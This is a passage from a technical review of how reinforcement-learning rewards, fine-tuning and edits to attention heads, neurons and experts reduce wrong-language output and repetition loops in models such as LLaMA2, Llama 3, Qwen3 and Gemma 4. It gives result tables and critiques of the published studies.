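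Ordinary fine-tuning can achieve much of the BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. The team also had LLaMAX translate each sentence 32 times, then fine-tuned it on the version of each with the highest WALAR reward. BLEU reached 18.8, compared with 19.5 for reinforcement learning. The gap was larger on xCOMET, which rose from 65.0 to 67.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 71.3 with reinforcement learning. But the researchers warn that xCOMET may favour a model trained with a similar neural score.

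Side effects on translation were small. Qwen3-8B's BLEU fell from 29.2 to 28.6 into English and rose from 1.3 to 3.4 into Swahili, which is still too low to be useful. Training with a reward can push a model to use a language it can already write, but it is a slow way to teach a new language.

Tencent's *Hy-MT2* (2026), a family of translation models for 33 languages, uses stricter rules. A simple filter first gives a reward of 0 to any translation with severe repetition or mixed languages. A language model then judges the rest, starting from 100 points and deducting 10 to 20 for a major error and 2 to 5 for a minor one. Using the wrong language or failing to translate at all brings the score to 0. The final reward is

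max(0, score / 100 − penalty), with penalty = min(0.5 × |L − Lᵣ| / Lᵣ, 0.5)

where L is the length of the translation and Lᵣ the length of the reference. A flawless translation that is 20% too long gets 0.9, and one that is twice as long as the reference gets 0.5. Beyond that point the penalty stops growing, so an output ten times too long loses no more than one that is twice too long. The length rule would therefore be weak protection against loops by itself, and the repetition filter has to catch them. Unlike WALAR, this design needs a reference translation for every training sentence.

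Fine-tuning can also cause problems when the reward depends only on output language. Choo and colleagues tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for a response without wrong-language text and −1 for any other. Responses kept getting shorter during training, and they left GRPO out of their comparison. A shorter response has fewer places for wrong-language text to appear, which makes a reward of +1 more likely. DeepSeek avoided this problem in R1 by adding its language reward to a reward for correct answers.

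GRPO can't improve a model's choice of language from a group of eight answers that are all in the wrong language, because they all get the same reward. Llama 3 70B answers in Korean only 0.8% of the time when asked to in English, so only about 6% of such groups would contain a correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on Korean examples doesn't have this problem and would be the better place to start. Liu and colleagues trained only on translation directions where the model's BLEU was between 1 and 20, which worked slightly better than training on all of them.

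### Loops too rare to learn from

Loops are often hard to train away because the model produces too few of them during training. If a model loops in one answer out of a thousand, a group of eight answers contains a loop less than 1% of the time. The model gets no feedback against looping from the other groups. Even a loop this rare can affect many users of a popular chatbot.

*Qwen-Scope* solves this by causing loops on purpose during training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO. In each group, the model writes all but one of the answers normally. For the last, the researchers strengthen one of the repetition features described earlier at every step, which tends to produce a loop. The reward program scores this answer with the others, so the model regularly has a bad example to learn from.

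The first attempt was to use features to produce better answers, which didn't work. Adjusting a feature can't make a long chain of reasoning correct, and it can make the text less fluent. This is a problem in answers the model learns to imitate, but bad examples don't have to be fluent.

They tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters and measured loops on about 10,000 prompts not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the share of looping answers only modestly. Training with induced loops reduced it steeply early in training, and eventually to a very low level in all three models. The models produced the test answers without any added feature, so training on artificial loops also reduced natural ones.

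The table shows how scores on other tests changed relative to the models before reinforcement learning, in points:

| Model | Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With induced loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Translation (BLEU) | +1.0 | +2.6 |
| | Multilingual mathematics | −0.3 | +5.6 |
| | Instruction following | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Translation (BLEU) | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| | Multilingual mathematics | +0.8 | +2.3 |
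| | Instruction following | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | Translation (BLEU) | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| | Multilingual mathematics | +1.1 | +5.8 |
| | Instruction following | +0.3 | −0.7 |

Mathematics scores improved in all three models, perhaps because an answer that loops never reaches a result. Instruction following got slightly worse in all three. Some instructions in that test ask the model to repeat the request word for word, so part of the drop could come from the models becoming less likely to repeat any text. The published scores combine these instructions with the others, and the drops are small enough to have other causes.

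Smaller developers may not need reinforcement learning. For the byte-level model in *One Byte, One Token*, fine-tuning on long, clean examples reduced looping, while training on a small set of preference pairs did not. Long examples at least show a model how extended text continues and ends, which short translations like those in the LLaMA2 experiment rarely do. The failure of the small preference set is consistent with Apple's results, which used more than 16,000 pairs from the model's own mistakes.

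## Can the errors be removed by editing parts of the model?

Researchers have partly removed both errors in small open models by changing a few attention heads or neurons, without retraining. The best edits removed 86% of wrong-language output in one translation direction and about three quarters of Gemma 4's loops on new prompts. But an edit changes every output, including those that were already fine, and some edits lower translation quality or replace one failure with another.

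### How to find the parts

To edit a model, researchers look for the components that drive an error, then switch them off, strengthen them or add something to their output. Finding the right components is the hard part. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and about 352,000 neurons, and many of those that contribute to an error also have useful functions.

Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that tell the model what to translate into which language. They worked in four steps:

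1. They wrote prompts with ten finished translations and recorded each head's average output.
2. They spoiled the prompts by pairing the source sentences with the wrong translations, so the examples no longer showed how to translate.
3. In a spoiled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts and measured how much more likely the correct translation became.
4. They repeated this for every head and averaged the gains over many prompts.

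If the correct translation had a probability of 0.10 with the spoiled prompt and 0.14 after the replacement, that head's score would be 0.04. Only a few heads scored much above the rest. For each direction, the researchers summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads into a "translation vector" and added it to the model's internal state at layer 11. This gives a model with a zero-shot prompt roughly the signal that ten examples would have given it.

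For neurons, they used a method called integrated gradients:

score = w × ∫₀¹ f′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, f(x) is the probability of the next token when the activation is x, and f′ is the slope of f. The integral equals f(w) − f(0), the probability lost by switching the neuron off. If a token has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.22 without the neuron, the score is 0.08. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

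A neuron that helps the model write "bis Freitag gesperrt" a second time may help it write those words whether or not they are a repeat. To exclude such neurons, the team also scored every neuron on the first copy of the phrase. They took the 300 highest-scoring neurons for the second copy, dropped any that were also in the top 300 for the first, and set the five highest-scoring remaining neurons to zero.

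### The translation vector

The plain translation vector greatly reduced wrong-language output, but it also lowered translation quality and caused more loops. From Chinese to English, it cut wrong-language output by 73% and BLEU by 37%, and in one-shot tests it raised the number of loops from about 42 to 242 in 11,856 translations. Over all four directions, loops rose from about 276 to more than 1,000.

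Wang and colleagues suspected that many of the 32 heads had nothing to do with the error. They reasoned that a head that helps the model recognise the target language should matter in every translation direction, so they kept only the heads that ranked in the top 100 in all four directions. That left 12 heads, all in the middle layers. They also divided the vector evenly among these heads instead of adding it in one place.

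The table gives the number of zero-shot translations in the wrong language, worked out from the published percentages:

| Direction | Texts | Wrong language: before → plain → refined vector | BLEU: before → plain → refined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 557 | 252 → 19 → 35 | 12.6 → 12.5 → 22.3 |
| English to Chinese | 2,074 | 678 → 203 → 204 | 16.3 → 19.3 → 20.4 |
| Chinese to English | 1,976 | 96 → 26 → 44 | 17.1 → 10.7 → 14.7 |
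| German to English | 549 | 12 → 3 → 8 | 35.3 → 23.4 → 35.2 |

The refined vector cut wrong-language output from English to German by 86% and raised BLEU by 77%. The edited model's BLEU score of 22.3 was still below the 25.4 that the unedited model reached with five examples in the prompt. One summary table in the paper lists these gains under the Chinese-to-English baseline, which makes the edit look far more effective for translation into English than it was.

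BLEU fell by 14% for Chinese-to-English translation. A drop would be expected because the edit affects every sentence. It put 52 translations into the right language but also altered the other 1,924, most of which needed no repair. Another reason, the researchers suggest, is that LLaMA2 also uses English to represent general concepts, so interfering with these heads disturbs translation into English in particular. Under either explanation, the edit makes sense only where the error is common.

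The refined vector worked fairly well in other tests. It reduced wrong-language output by 53% to 80% with four other English-to-Chinese templates, though by only 9% with the question template that failed 99% of the time. The reductions in LLaMA2-13B were 47% to 82%. Scores on five general tests, including MMLU, changed by at most 1.2 points. The team calls the extra computation marginal, but the average time per translation rose from 1.62 to 2.22 seconds. A better implementation could probably remove much of that delay.

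A more serious gap is that the paper reports loops only for the plain vector, so its results don't show whether the refined vector still causes them.

### Neurons behind English answers

Nie and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B. They had already traced its English answers to the last few layers, so they looked there for neurons to switch off. For each language they chose 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons, in three different ways:

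| How they chose the neurons | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No edit | 35.7% |
| Neurons that most often ranked as important at confusion points | 35.8% |
| Neurons with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Neurons whose importance fell most in a multilingual version of the model | 77.8% |

The first method had no effect, which suggests that switching off 100 influential neurons isn't enough by itself. Neurons that matter at confusion points may also matter everywhere else. Comparing the model with a version that rarely makes the error is a better way to separate these neurons from those that matter specifically at confusion points.

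The gains differed a lot between languages. With the comparative method, the share of lines written correctly rose from 28% to 89% in Russian and from 23% to 81% in German, but only from 24% to 40% in Korean and from 17% to 50% in Japanese. The model with multilingual training wrote 94% to 100% of lines correctly, and the edited model came within ten points of it in only four of 14 languages (Portuguese, Chinese, Italian and Spanish). These figures don't really support Nie and colleagues' conclusion that editing matches multilingual training for most languages.

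Side effects were small on average. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and sentiment classification barely changed. But XNLI accuracy fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, while it rose in Turkish and Spanish. The edit also worked on prompts that weren't used to choose the neurons, raising the share of correct lines from 40% to 74%.

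The practical case for this edit is weak, because finding the neurons requires a multilingual version of the same model, and anyone who has that version could use it instead. However, the researchers point out that the trained model sometimes added HTML tags to its answers, presumably picked up from its training data, and that the edited model didn't. Each edit is also specific to one language, and the team tested only questions written in the target language, not English requests for an answer in Korean.

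### Repetition neurons

For loops, Wang and colleagues again kept only the components that their search found in every direction. Five neurons survived, in layers 7 to 16. Setting them to zero reduced loops by 19% to 39%, with almost no effect on BLEU:

| Direction | Loops in one-shot tests | Change in loops | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 47 → 34 | −28% | +0.4% |
| English to Chinese | 182 → 147 | −19% | −0.2% |
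| Chinese to English | about 42 → 31 | −26% | +0.5% |
| German to English | 5 → 3 | −39% | +0.7% |

The total number of loops fell from about 276 to 215, roughly what LoRA fine-tuning achieved. The result didn't carry over to LLaMA2-13B, where the same procedure left loops unchanged in one translation direction and raised them from about 11 to 17 in another. German to English produced no loops in the training data, so the five neurons presumably come from the other three directions.

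The team also tried a separate edit for each loop. For Chinese to English, editing the neurons with the most effect on the first repeated token stopped 61% of the loops, compared with 29% when neurons were chosen by their effect on the whole repeated phrase. A loop seems easier to prevent at the token where it starts, but this kind of edit needs a new search for every failure.

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) independently worked on the same idea with a simpler method. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared every neuron's average activation in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons whose activation rose most "repetition neurons". Most were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

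Switching off repetition neurons at the point where a text began to repeat reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had a smaller effect. In one example, Gemma 2B was listing features of a house when it began repeating "The driveway?" With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it continued in ordinary sentences. The researchers estimate that these neurons account for about 30% of the problem and do not explain the other 70%.

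In the reverse test, which strengthened the neurons in the middle of normal text, the model finished its sentence and then began to copy what it had written earlier. Strengthening random neurons also caused many loops, so general disturbance can start a loop too.

Repetition neurons may depend on language. Switching them off made a Japanese model much worse at predicting English text, which didn't happen in the three English models. If they do depend on language, that would count against the assumption that the same components matter in every translation direction. But the comparison is between different models and uses only English text, so the Japanese model may just be more fragile in English.

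Repetition neurons also help a model recognise patterns from examples in its prompt. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples of letter patterns, such as "XHXH", asked it to classify a new one, and measured how many true patterns it recognised. Removing repetition neurons from the last layers lowered this number by up to 60%. Removing just three induction heads lowered it by about 75% on the letter tasks. Removing repetition neurons from the middle layers lowered it much less and still reduced repetition.

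Removing late-layer repetition neurons or induction heads might stop some loops but also make the model worse at following worked examples, which are one of the best remedies for a base model's wrong-language output in translation. Middle-layer neurons look like a safer target, and the five that Wang and colleagues found are in or near the middle layers.

In their repetition study, Zhang and colleagues instead damped part of the internal state in an early layer, which cut deliberately induced loops by 57% on average. Plain n-gram blocking stopped more loops.

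### Do the two errors share components?

The two errors respond to different edits. The translation vector reduces wrong-language output but increases loops. Wang and colleagues also doubled the activation of five neurons that support translation. This changed wrong-language output by between −19% and +8% and hardly affected loops. They conclude that attention heads handle the target language and neurons handle repetition.

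Their results do count against a common source, because an edit that repaired one error should usually help with the other if a single fault caused both. They are much less convincing as evidence that heads cause wrong-language output and neurons cause loops. Nie and colleagues corrected the output language by editing neurons alone, and induction heads are the standard explanation for copying. In the LLaMA2 experiments, the team also didn't search for heads that cause loops, and it doesn't report whether the repetition neurons affect wrong-language output.

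The sharp rise in loops suggests that the errors aren't fully independent either. The translation vector imitates the effect of ten examples in the prompt, and strengthening the model's tendency to continue a pattern may well encourage copying. Or the vector might just disturb the model's internal state, as strengthening random neurons did. A cleaner test would apply each edit to the same model and count both types of error after each one.

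### Editing the weights of Gemma 4

The edits described so far act while the model runs. Lazaridis and colleagues instead wrote their edits into the weights of four Gemma 4 models, so the edited models need no special software and run at normal speed.

They recorded one looping answer per model and switched off the attention or the neurons of each layer in turn to see which layers affected the next token of the loop. In the promising layers, they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, a quick estimate of the effect of switching each one off. They then tested the leading candidates on complete answers. This last step was important because in E2B, the smallest model, the signal was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12.

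The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. The researchers looked for experts that the router chose far more often during a loop, and switched off three. The router had chosen these three for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% inside it.

The table gives the number of looping answers. The new prompts are the reworded ones and the two harmless lists from the team's later test, run with new random seeds. The random edits had the same size and location as the chosen ones, and the figure is an average over five of them:

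| Model | Edit | Original prompts (128 runs) | New prompts (96 runs) | New prompts, random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one tripled | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Three neurons removed | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 26B | Three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons removed | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| All | | 51 → 6 | 46 → 12 | 33.4 |

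The edits reduced loops on the new prompts from 46 to 12 in 384 runs. But random edits removed more than a quarter of the loops, and in the 26B model they worked as well as the chosen edit. There is good evidence that the researchers found the right components in E4B, and in 31B with reasoning on. All the loops came from four prompts. After accounting for this, the overall reduction is still distinguishable from chance, but the reduction in any single model is not.

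In E2B, reversing a single neuron removed all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the new prompts, it cured five of the six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. The two-neuron version did better on loops, but it produced only about 70% of the items on lists with a known length, down from 80%, and 78% of its answers ended normally, down from 91%. The other models had no comparable losses, and standard benchmark scores changed by only a point or two in most cases.

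The rankings behind these edits were unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the search on six looping answers each from E4B and 31B, the layer with the strongest signal never matched the one they had edited. The top-100 lists of neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and about 20% in 31B. They therefore use the rankings only to suggest candidates.

They also got the opposite result from Wang and colleagues on shared components. In 31B, removing only the neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts left 9 to 11 loops in 64 runs, compared with 13 before. Removing 1,000 neurons chosen from one prompt and 100 from the other left none. One prompt leads to a loop on the title "The Message" and the other to a loop on "The Detail", and each loop seems to depend on its own neurons. Both results could be right, because translation into different languages may have more in common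 than two lists of television episodes. The evidence from 31B is weaker, though, because the team apparently ranked its neurons from one recorded loop per prompt, while Wang and colleagues averaged over every loop in their training data.

Editing neurons also works to some extent outside Gemma. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons cut the number of looping answers from 181 to 104 out of 400, as counted by Liquid AI's detector. Training with Antidoom, which uses preference pairs built at the point where a loop starts, cut it to zero. That training needed 20,000 pairs, and a longer run lowered six of seven ability scores. On Gemma 4 E4B, which yielded only 2,080 pairs, the training didn't reduce loops, while removing three neurons cut them from 18 to 2.

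### Loops that turn into something else

An answer can stop looping and still fail by running to the length limit. Of the 181 looping Qwen answers, the edit stopped the repetition in 111, but 54 of those still ran to the limit. Antidoom stopped it in all 181, but 113 still ran to the limit.

In the larger Gemma models, the edits mostly turned loops into doom looping. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the models 4,000 or 8,000 tokens for their three hardest prompts, with reasoning on. "Endless" counts answers that were still correcting themselves when the tokens ran out:

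| Model | Version | Tight or soft loop | Endless | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | Unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| | Edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| | Edited, repetition penalty of 1.15 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B | Unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| | Edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| | Edited, repetition penalty of 1.15 | 7 | 19 | 22 |

The edit alone reduced the number of answers that looped, but it also reduced the number that finished. Adding a mild repetition penalty helped a lot, but most of the gain came from the penalty rather than the edit, since the unedited models finished 29 and 18 answers with the same penalty.

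Before giving its list of constellations, the unedited 31B model often checked that it had covered every letter of the alphabet. The edited model also lost this useful check, and it completed the list in one of eight runs at the shorter limit, compared with five of eight for the unedited model. In the 26B model, switching off the experts that were active during doom looping removed some late loops but made the model loop on the Pokémon list in five of eight runs, where it hadn't looped before. The experts involved in endless self-correction probably also do ordinary checking, which would make them poor candidates for removal.
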